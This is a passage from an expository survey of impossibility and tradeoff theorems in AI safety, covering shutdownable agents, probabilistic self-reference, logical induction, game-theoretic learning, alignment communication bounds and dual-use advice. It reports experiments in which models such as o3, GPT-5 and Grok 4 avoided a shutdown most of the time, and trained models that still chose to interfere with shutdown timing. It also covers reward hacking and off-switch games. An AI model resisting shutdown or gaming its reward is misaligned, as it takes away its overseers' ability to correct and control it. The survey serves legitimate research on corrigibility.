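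A harder test was whether the models would accept lower scores to avoid shutdown, a choice the training questions had never offered. In one question, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing the chances to 30% and 70%, but each draft then scores one point less. Doing so raises the average score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score whichever shutdown time occurs, so a neutral model should never do it.

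| Model | Average probability of interfering | Share of questions where interfering was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice. Added randomness alone can't explain this, because it would have moved the probabilities towards 50%. In control questions, Qwen still correctly favoured changing the shutdown time when this improved the result for every length. Llama became less likely to do so, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against changing the shutdown time.

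But a neutral agent never sacrifices anything to interfere, whereas these models gave interfering a probability of 23% to 30%. They satisfied POST almost perfectly on the earlier test, so if the proof is sound, they must fail at least one of its other conditions, such as not sacrificing anything to change the odds between outcomes they have no preference among. Thornley expects competent agents to meet those conditions by default. More capable models may do better, but the proof can't guarantee it.

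The test also consisted of single multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded the probability the models gave each answer and did not have them carry out any task. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves computer-using agents and longer tasks for future work.

### Trading down

A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy by the agent's own preferences. Suppose a POST agent is due to have a short life with 5 facts, and someone offers to exchange it for a long life with 3 facts. The agent has no preference between them, so it may agree. If someone then offers it a short life with 4 facts, it may agree again for the same reason. It now has a short life with 4 facts when it could have kept one with 5.

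John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that gaps in an agent's preferences could lead it to accept bad exchanges, and that an agent that noticed this could do better by committing in advance to a policy about which exchanges to accept. Doing so would fill in the gaps that were supposed to keep it neutral about shutdown, and it would end up acting as though its preferences were complete.

Sami Petersen replied the same year with theorems about an agent that follows one extra rule. Among the plans it would otherwise accept, it avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have had earlier. After giving up the short life with 5 facts, it may keep the long life with 3, but it won't accept a short life with 4. Petersen proved that an agent following a rule of this kind avoids dominated strategies, even under uncertainty, and that its behaviour is not equivalent to that of an agent with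 complete preferences.

Thornley similarly answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes present choices depend on past ones. Thornley replies that designers only need to know whether an agent can behave this way, which it can.

This answers the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies. It doesn't show that training will produce an agent that follows the extra rule, or that an agent able to modify itself will keep its preferences incomplete. Still, the problem may rarely arise in practice. If all real choices are between lotteries containing the same lengths of life, a neutral agent's preferences among those lotteries can be complete.

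### Would a trained agent resist at all?

Thorstad questions whether the theorems describe the case that matters, since the First Theorem is about an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked, either because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful or because the agent cares about what people want. An agent that shuts down for the second reason fails the condition that it not mind whether it has manipulated the button.

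This is a version of the strawman charge, and it is partly right. Thornley's theorems don't show that an agent would continue into a catastrophe after someone urgently warned it. But Thornley wants to protect people when they have failed to make an agent care about what they want, so he can't assume that it does. How much the theorems matter depends on how likely that failure is, which they don't establish.

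*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can have reason to avoid shutdown even when it and a rational person want exactly the same thing. The two have different information, so the AI may know something the person doesn't. Changes that one would expect to make the AI more willing to accept shutdown can sometimes make it less willing.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published another theorem, about trained agents, in 2023. It assumes that every reward function that fits the training data is equally likely. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of these two outcomes turns any reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that doesn't. The chance that the agent shuts down is therefore at most about half, and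 falls towards zero as the number of such states grows.

Thorstad objects that trained networks apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a convincing objection to the assumption of equal likelihood, but it doesn't show how well a model's compliance with shutdown requests carries over to new situations.

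The experiments that Thorstad reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains much of the behaviour. But the experiments tested models from 2025 in settings where no catastrophe was at stake.

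Thorstad also argues that POST makes an agent give up a lot of value. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 3, an agent that always takes the longer life gets 3, but a neutral one averages 2.5. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. As Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the published usefulness scores don't count this loss, because they measure what an agent collects only against what it could have collected in the life it chose.

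An agent that gives no weight to staying in operation can give up the chance of a larger gain for a smaller one, like the agent that steals $2 and loses the chance of another $100. This drawback remains even if, as Thornley could reply, agents in the real world don't choose their exact length of life and so won't toss a coin over it. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how likely a less neutral agent would be to resist shutdown, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about that.

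### Putting obedience first

In 2025 Aran Nayebi took a different approach that keeps preferences complete. Nayebi's agent has five utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact on the world, and doing its task. No gain in a lower-priority function makes up for a loss in a higher-priority one. In Thornley's terms, this design drops the condition that the agent not care whether it manipulates the button.

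Nayebi proved that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game where the person and the agent have different information. Another theorem covers many steps and agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability that the agent violates a safety property, allowing for small errors in what the agent has learned and in its planning.

Large enough errors in the learned obedience score can let other goals outweigh obedience. Suppose obeying scores 1, disobeying scores 0, and all the other goals together can add at most 10. Multiplying the obedience score by 11 then ensures that obeying always comes first. But if the agent has learned to score obeying at 0.9 and disobeying at 0.1, the difference is only 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, and a task reward above 8.8 can outweigh it.

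The strict order addresses Thornley's worry that an aversion to touching the button might be too weak, but not that it might be too narrow. The agent still has to recognise every way of interfering with people's control, and the theorem assumes that it has learned this nearly correctly. POST requires less, since anyone can observe when an agent shut down and reward it accordingly. Nayebi also proved that if an attacker can modify the agent, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, though an algorithm can check for violations over a limited number of steps.

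The two routes can also be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI learns what a person wants from the person's choices. Each option has two parts, an outcome and an instruction to shut down or not, and the person's preferences about one part should not depend on the other. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one, much as in Nayebi's ranking. An agent with such utilities could rank an instruction to shut down above any number of delivered parcels and still lack a preference between some outcomes.

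## Impossibility results escaped by asking for less

Thornley avoids his own theorems by dropping the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, while still requiring the agent to leave the button alone. Some researchers who study how agents reason have instead left the agent mostly unchanged and asked for a slightly weaker property than the one a theorem had ruled out. Whether this counts as an escape depends on why people wanted the original property.

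### Truth to within any margin

In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that no language rich enough to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose such a language had a predicate True such that, for every sentence φ, True('φ') holds exactly when φ does. Gödel's methods would let us write a sentence G that is equivalent to "True('G') does not hold", so G would hold exactly when it didn't.

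One usual response is to discuss truth only in a second, richer language. Another is to accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, quotes a complaint that the second response leaves the language with no predicate for telling which of its sentences are undefined. The draft replaces truth with an agent's probability *P* and lets the language refer to *P*.

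Exact self-knowledge about *P* leads to the same trouble. Let G be the sentence "You give this sentence a probability below 30%." If you do, then G is true, and if you know your own probabilities you should be certain of it. If you don't, then G is false, and you should give it a probability of 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore required only that

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Rightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\text{'}\varphi\text{'})<b\big)=1.$$

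An agent that gives G a probability of exactly 30% can meet this condition. It is certain that the probability it assigns to G lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and likewise for any narrower interval around 30%, but it isn't certain on which side of 30% the probability lies. It gives a 30% chance that the probability is slightly under 30%, which is what G amounts to, and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. A fixed-point theorem shows that some *P* satisfies the condition for every sentence at once, but not how to compute it.

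Here the negative results clearly came first. MIRI called the construction a loophole in Tarski's theorem. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where the four spent a week proving that version after version either couldn't work or wouldn't help with self-modifying AI. The surviving version came a day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky wrote that without the goal of building a trustworthy agent, they would have had only another batch of impossibility results.

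Later work by logicians suggests that they could not have asked for much more. Many philosophers accept the rule that your probability for φ, conditional on that probability being *a*, should be *a*, and Bas van Fraassen thought it uncontroversial. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) proved that the rule contradicts a minimal set of probability axioms once sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Let λ be the sentence "my probability for λ is below 1". If the agent's probability for λ is 1, then λ is false, so conditional on that probability being 1, λ should get probability 0, but the rule requires 1. The agent can avoid this conflict only by giving probability 0 to the claim that its probability for λ is 1. It is then certain of λ, which makes that claim true. The agent can prove this, so it must also give the claim probability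 1, which is a contradiction.

### What the margin costs

An infinitesimal error seems harmless when an agent is describing its own beliefs. Christiano compared it to writing software, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. The error matters more when the agent has to choose.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example in which an agent with consistent beliefs takes the worse of two options. Let G now be "my probability for G is below 10%", and let the agent give it exactly 10%. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth $9. Option B pays $5. Suppose the agent is sure that it will take B. Then it gives taking A only an infinitesimal probability, and the reflection condition doesn't constrain what it believes *given* that it takes A. It can believe that G would probably be true in that case, value A at less than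 $5, and take B.

The original aim was an agent that could trust successors as powerful as itself, despite Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky said at the time that nobody had shown that the new logic achieved this. The logic turned out to allow the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for a later one to press. Fallenstein had written a report on procrastination in probabilistic logic by May 2014, when MIRI's *New paper* (2014) appeared.

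Adding the usual axiom that infinitely many zero chances add up to zero is not a satisfactory way to exclude the paradox. Cieśliński and colleagues examined a theory with such an axiom. The theory is consistent, but for some property F, it proves that 0 has F, that 1 has F, and so on for each number, and also that some number lacks F. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. The weakened property therefore gives the agent a usable way to talk about its own beliefs, but not the trust that Yudkowsky wanted.

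### Learning from examples

Tarski's theorem also limits probabilities for mathematical statements. If an agent gave probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, its probabilities would define truth, so nobody could define them in arithmetic, let alone compute them. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask less of their agent. It must give probability 1 only to what is provable, and the probability it gives to one or the other of two incompatible statements being true must be the sum of their probabilities.

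No program can compute these probabilities either. If one could, we could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each sentence or its negation, choosing one that keeps the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. A program could then list a consistent set of axioms and consequences that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel proved impossible.

A program can approach such probabilities in the limit, but Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice because the program's output never shows how far it is from the true value.

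Learning in the limit also has a drawback. Suppose an agent revises its probabilities as it computes, and they eventually settle down. If a generalisation such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is true, it seems reasonable to want the agent to approach certainty about it as it keeps seeing confirming cases. In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved, under some plausible conditions, that an agent that always does this will come to disbelieve some true statements of the more complex form "for every *x* there is a *y*". An example of this form is "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes". MIRI released their report in December 2014.

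To see why, let *Pₙ(S)* be the agent's probability for *S* after *n* steps of computation, where *S* is the self-referring sentence "For every positive fraction and every step, there is a later step *n* at which *Pₙ(S)* is below that fraction."

Suppose *S* is false. Then from some step on, *Pₙ(S)* never drops below some fraction, say 1/50 after step 1,000. The agent can check this true generalisation one step at a time, so it approaches certainty about it. But the generalisation contradicts *S*, so *Pₙ(S)* must approach 0 and eventually drop below 1/50, which contradicts the assumption. So *S* is true, and since *Pₙ(S)* settles down, it can only settle at 0.

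An agent can avoid this by never becoming certain of generalisations it can't prove. The agent gives up little by doing so, since mathematicians also distinguish a conjecture with a trillion confirmed cases from a theorem.

### True theorems that mislead

Demski later found a problem for agents that start with computable probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule whenever they see a proof. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push such an agent's belief in certain statements up and down forever without telling it anything false.

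In the simplest version, let *A* be a statement that the agent is unsure about. No program can sort all provable sentences from all refutable ones. If the agent gave more than 50%, on the supposition that *A* is true, to every provable sentence and to no refutable one, its probabilities would do exactly that. So there must be some theorem *B* to which it gives at most 50%, supposing *A*. (If the failure is a refutable sentence above 50%, take its negation as *B*.)

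Since *B* is a theorem, "*A* implies *B*" is a theorem too. The manipulator shows the agent a proof of this. The agent has to discard every possibility in which *A* is true and *B* false, which is at least half the probability it gave to *A*, but it discards nothing from the possibilities in which *A* is false:

$$\frac{P(A\mid A\to B)}{P(\neg A\mid A\to B)}=\frac{P(A\wedge B)}{P(\neg A)}\le\frac12\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

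If the agent started by giving *A* a probability of 50%, ten such theorems bring it down to 0.1% or less. Theorems of the form "not-*A* implies *B*" then push it up again. Demski compared the drop to losing some faith in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the size of the original. Demski worried less about malicious teachers than about an agent misleading itself through the order in which it happens to look for proofs.

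Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's way around the result as the answer to a question the earlier post had left open. Eisenstat's agent imagines that nature draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution μ, discards any that contradict earlier ones by propositional logic, and announces the rest. When the agent sees a proof of "*A* implies *B*", it updates on the fact that this sentence was announced next, not just on the fact that it is true.

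Nature could announce any undecided sentence next, so if μ gives 1% each to *A* and its negation, the agent's probability for *A* stays between 1% and 99% until someone proves or refutes *A*. The probabilities eventually converge to values that depend on which sentences nature announces, but not on their order.

The agent can recognise only contradictions that simple logic reveals, and it is limited to one crude theory about where proofs come from. A participant in the discussion of *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* explained that the agent never concludes that somebody is choosing its evidence, and always expects the next sentence to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

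Another reader pointed out that μ must sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. For every other sentence, the guarantee allows the agent's probability to swing from under 1% to over 99% before it settles. Eisenstat's agent does what Demski asked for in the long run, but it offers little protection to someone who has to rely today on the probability it gives an ordinary conjecture.

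### A market in mathematical statements

The best-known construction in this area weakens the requirement of coherence. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it daily. The probabilities on a given day may contradict one another and have to meet only one condition, which treats them as prices.

Imagine that a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time may earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.)

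Many other properties follow from this. If a statement and its negation both cost 40 cents day after day, a trader can keep buying one share of each for 80 cents, knowing that one of them is worth $1. So the two prices must eventually add up to about $1. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 70 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, making 40 cents per cycle with only 30 cents at risk. So every price must settle down, whatever order the proofs arrive in. This protects the algorithm from Demski's manipulator, even though the algorithm doesn't update by Bayes' rule.

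Logical inductors also have a kind of self-trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) introduces it by recalling that the hope for a deductive version had been dashed, and suggests that it is still desirable for reasoners to trust themselves fairly well, most of the time. Let φ be a statement, and let *f(n)* be some day after day *n*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf 1_\varphi\cdot I\big]\ \gtrsim\ 0.7\cdot\mathbb{E}_n[I],$$

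where 𝔼ₙ is what the reasoner expects on day *n*, **1**_φ is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and *I* is a test of whether the reasoner will give φ more than 70% on day *f(n)*. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In words, supposing that it will later give φ more than 70%, the reasoner already thinks φ at least about 70% likely.

The weakening is that *I* rises gradually, for example from 0 at 70% to 1 at 71%, so the reasoner sees its later beliefs only with limited precision. A sharp test, which jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 70%, would allow sentences like G. Christiano and colleagues made the same concession, but logical inductors are computable and the margin has a definite size.

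This comes closer than anything in the 2013 draft to the kind of trust in a successor that people wanted. A reasoner can defer to a later version of itself that has thought for longer, without being able to predict what that version will conclude. But it trusts only the later version's beliefs, not its actions, and the guarantee holds only in the long run. An agent about to make an irreversible change to itself on day 50 can't rely on that guarantee, because the shortfall may not have vanished by then.

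It is harder to say how far negative results prompted this work. The self-trust property was clearly a response to one, but the criterion itself came from analogies with stock trading. Mercier and colleagues reached the same point from philosophy ten years later, without citing logical induction. They write that an impossibility result "clearly lays out the options". After working through those options, they conclude that the agent shouldn't have to know every theorem in advance, though they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logic as it goes. Two groups that started from similar obstacles thus chose to weaken the same requirement, which is some evidence that the theorems themselves favor that choice.

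### Players who predict each other

An agent that reasons about other agents faces a related difficulty, because they are reasoning about it too. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever will approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do noticeably better by changing strategy alone, if they meet certain conditions. This happens if each player has a prior over the others' strategies, gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, and plays the best reply to its beliefs.

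The condition about weight is called a grain of truth. It's hard to satisfy because it requires a set of strategies that contains the best reply to beliefs about the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect for ever". The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies has the same form, so it is in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

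John Nachbar proved that for many games no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state them as follows:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: the set also contains simple variations on its strategies, such as swapping two actions.
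- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one whose every move the first would make with at least some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Matching pennies shows how they conflict. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Alice's strategy is a nearly best reply to her beliefs. By purity, there is a deterministic strategy *s* close to hers. By symmetry, Bob may be using the strategy "work out what *s* would show, and show the other side", which beats *s* in every round. But Alice learns to predict Bob, and once she can, she could win every round by matching him. Her strategy is close to *s*, so it was not a nearly best reply.

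Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, exact equality has probability zero, so rational players don't randomise. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them could win by switching and doesn't.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

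Leike and colleagues solved the problem with reflective oracles, which can answer questions even about programs that consult them. The strategies in their set are programs with access to such an oracle. A query specifies a program and a number *p*, and the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*. The answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

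The oracle may give either answer when a program is exactly as likely to output 1 as 0, and this small freedom removes the usual paradox. Take a program that queries the oracle about which of the two it is more likely to output, then outputs the other. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed. The randomness also removes so much information that nobody can use the oracle to solve the halting problem.

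With such an oracle, a player can reason about an opponent who is reasoning about the player. The resulting set contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies to beliefs about the set, so including tit-for-tat no longer leaves a best reply outside it.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's purity condition fails. Given a list of all programs, one strategy asks the oracle in round *t* what the *t*-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program appears somewhere in the list, and in that round it makes a move that the strategy never makes. So no deterministic strategy in the set stays close to this one.

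Their escape from Foster and Young's argument is more delicate. Their set does not include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and some programs in the players' beliefs never halt, so the oracle has to choose outputs for them. These choices can shift the players' expectations enough to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's argument still holds for players whose payoffs do vary at random.

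The 2025 paper also corrects the 2016 one. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, because it focused on players who don't know what game they are playing. The 2025 paper proves that Bayesian players who know the repeated game do approach equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about later rounds, they end up showing each side about half the time.

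In unknown games, Bayesian players can fail for the same reason as AIXI. Suppose Alice shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and Bob, who wins when their coins differ, always shows heads. Bob wins only a third of the rounds, though he could win them all. His dogmatic prior makes him expect disaster if he changes, so he never does. Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and they approach equilibrium in any computable game.

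Nachbar's theorem does not seem to have led anyone to this solution. Both papers cite the impossibility results as evidence that the problem is hard, and the 2025 paper discusses afterwards why its construction doesn't violate them. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, researchers derived reflective oracles from Christiano's probabilistic logic, so the negative result behind them is Tarski's. Nachbar's theorem was useful mainly as a check, since it implied that one of the four conditions had to fail and researchers could then find out which.

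The weaker oracle is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's purpose. Players never wanted purity for its own sake, and real people do randomise. The oracle has larger gaps as an account of how actual agents might come to understand each other. All the players must share one oracle, which settles in advance how their beliefs about one another fit together. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as we like, but we don't know when the approximation is good enough.

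Equilibrium is also a weaker goal than it may sound. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may never learn to cooperate, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

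## Theorems that put a price on safety properties

Designers can more easily decide which requirement to weaken if they know what each one takes to satisfy. A lower bound can show the minimum resources a requirement needs, and a tradeoff theorem identifies what designers must give up to keep something else. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey classifies such results under intractability and tradeoffs.

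### Agreement by exchanging messages

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of *N* agents, some human and some AI, considers *M* objectives, each of which scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. Each agent has its own prior over the states, and private information that lets it tell some states apart. The agents announce their current estimates of the scores. An agent that hears an estimate rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else, then updates its own estimate. The group has agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates are very likely to be within a tolerance ε of each other.

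Suppose Ana and the delivery robot have to score a route. The score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for quietness, which only Ana knows, and one for battery use, which only the robot knows. Each thinks the other's number is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If Ana's number is 0.9 and the robot's is 0.1, Ana estimates (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 and the robot estimates 0.3. Each then sends the other three bits, enough to identify which eighth of the range its number lies in. Ana's estimate becomes 0.48 and the robot's 0.52. With three bits each, their estimates can't differ by more than 1/16. Halving that bound takes one more bit from each.

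Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some objectives and priors, every method of reaching agreement needs at least

$$\text{constant}\times M\,N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the bound already allows the agents unlimited computing power. The *N*² comes from counting pairs of agents, and the first version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves the bound pair by pair. If every pair needed Ana and the robot's six bits for every objective, the totals would be:

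| Objectives | Agents | Pairs | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | about 3 billion |

Three billion bits is about 375 megabytes, which a computer can handle easily. But each agent's share is 3 million bits, and a person answering a yes-or-no question every five seconds would need almost six months without sleep to supply them. If every state of the world has a separate objective, the number of bits becomes unmanageable for machines too, since 30 yes-or-no features already give about a billion states.

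The number of states, *D*, also matters when agents start with different priors. For one natural class of methods, in which the agents first construct a shared prior and each message changes beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a higher bound that grows in proportion to *D*. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles *D*, and so doubles that part of the bound.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives for AI. For that list, he proposes the ranked set of goals for corrigibility. He also advises concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

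### Best-case agents with worst-case problems

Nayebi calls his model a best case, because the agents are rational and their messages arrive intact, and he argues that alignment can only be harder in practice. But the theorem is about worst-case problems, since it shows only that *some* objectives and priors make alignment this hard. A real group of less rational agents could still face a much easier problem.

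In the route example, if 100 agents each know one number and the score is the average, 99 of them can report to the remaining agent, who works out the average and sends it back to each of them. This takes 198 messages, whereas one message per pair would take 4,950. Real objectives also overlap, so once Ana and the robot agree about driving past a school, they have probably settled most of what they need to know about driving past a nursery.

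The advice to choose few objectives is sensible, but the general bound supports it only weakly. Cutting ten objectives to five halves the bound, which would rarely justify dropping something people care about. The bound is a much better argument against writing a separate objective for every situation.

Nayebi calculates an upper bound of more than $10^{10^{13}}$ steps for two agents with limited computing power, a shared prior and a very loose tolerance of 1/2 to reach agreement. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the bound only guarantees that a particular method will finish within that many steps. It doesn't show that agreement has to take so long.

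Another result is a true lower bound for agents that learn each other's views by sampling. If two agents disagree only about a situation that comes up once in a million samples, they need around a million samples to have a good chance of noticing. Nayebi makes the situation exponentially rarer as *D* grows, and concludes that "reward hacking", in which an AI exploits gaps in how people score it, is "globally inevitable". The proof shows only that random sampling can miss a disagreement, not that an AI will find and exploit it. Someone who already suspects where the disagreement is can test that situation directly, so the result still supports Nayebi's advice about where to concentrate oversight.

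### Advice that an attacker can also read

A chatbot may refuse to help someone upset a coworker, but list the same tactics for someone who claims to expect a coworker to use them. Ida Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues ask whether there is always another answer that would help only the honest person.

They study a game in which a defender and an attacker each choose an action once, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs, but finding the best strategy may be too hard for them. An AI with unlimited computing power can advise them. For example, suppose a successful attack costs the defender 3 at a depot and 1 at a bridge, and the defender can guard only one:

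| | Attack the depot | Attack the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the depot | 0 | −1 |
| Guard the bridge | −3 | 0 |

The defender should guard the depot three quarters of the time, which gives an average of −0.75 against either attack. An attacker who learns this sees that the defender uses both defences, and looks for the mix of attacks that makes the two equally good for the defender. If the attacker chooses the depot with probability *q*, then 1 − *q* = 3*q*, so *q* is 1/4.

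Anyone can solve a game this small. In a large game, the hard part is finding which of the many options belong in the best mix. The defender's strategy gives this away, and what remains is a system of linear equations. The main theorem is that an AI can't have all three of these properties:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender work out their best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker still can't work out theirs.
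- No situational awareness: the AI gives the same advice to everyone, in a form that everyone can read.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. It also excludes games with certain exact ties, which almost no game has. The proof is that any advice that lets the defender find their strategy also lets the attacker find it, and the attacker then solves the equations.

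The harm is milder than the name suggests. A defender who follows the advice in the example still averages −0.75, even if the attacker knows the advice. In any game of this type, the best strategy guarantees the defender a certain average whatever the attacker does, and an informed attacker can only stop the defender from doing better than that. The people most at risk are other defenders, who did not ask for the advice.

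The players' limits are also artificial. Ordinary computers can solve games of this kind with thousands of options, so neither side would usually need the AI. Conitzer and colleagues therefore give a second version based on a harder problem, in which the defender divides resources of various strengths between two targets. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the resources can be split into two groups of equal total strength. If the strengths are 3, 5 and 8, they can (3 + 5 = 8), and the attacker should choose the first target two thirds of the time. If they are 3, 5 and 6, they can't, and the attacker should choose each target half the time. The defender's best strategy uses an equal split whenever one exists, so publishing that strategy reveals whether there is one.

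No known method finds equal splits quickly in every case, but typical cases can be easy. Sixty resources can be divided in about 10¹⁸ ways. If their strengths are whole numbers up to 1,000, though, an attacker can go through the resources one at a time and record which totals are possible. Tracking at most 30,000 totals takes under 2 million steps, so the attacker gains nothing from the advice.

### Choosing what to give up

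Like Thornley, Conitzer and colleagues go through the theorem's properties to see which ones a designer could weaken. The AI could learn more about who is asking. A company can screen its users, as AI companies already do when they give selected organisations early access to new models. The chatbot could ask the worried employee what has happened so far and how it felt, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. But attackers can make up experiences, or behave well until they get something valuable, so these checks work only if pretending is more trouble than the advice is worth to them.

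The designer could also make the advice less exact, but that makes the AI less useful to honest users. Competition pushes companies to make the advice more exact.

A flat impossibility result would also have produced this list of options. To choose among them, a designer needs to know how much is lost under each one, which the paper's smaller games show but its main theorem doesn't. In one game, two players each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each expects half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects three quarters, but if it tells both players, each gets half. So when the AI can't speak privately to the defender, the defender's expected share drops by a quarter of the treasure.

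In another game, some facts help only the defender and others help only the attacker. Publishing everything leaves the defender's average at 1/2, while publishing only the facts that help the defender raises it to 3/4. So the tradeoff can disappear when the AI can choose which facts to reveal.

Being able to help can even be a disadvantage. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which launches a minor attack, giving the defender a payoff of 2. An AI that acts to help the defender will announce when the defender is strong, and the attacker then stays away, which raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker now infers from silence that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which lowers the payoff to −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI would do better if it could commit in advance to saying nothing.

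These games are useful as examples, but their numbers aren't estimates for real chatbots. The paper acknowledges that its AI is far more capable than any real system, and that most real conflicts are not zero-sum and last longer than one exchange.

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a player who gets advice from a machine learning model while repeatedly facing an opponent who learns. The player wants a payoff close to the best a committed strategy can get when the advice is good, and about as high as the best fixed action's when the advice is bad. The paper proves that in some games no method guarantees both. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *Position* that training on human feedback can't represent diverse values, stay computationally tractable and resist manipulation all at once.

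### When the conjecture underneath fails

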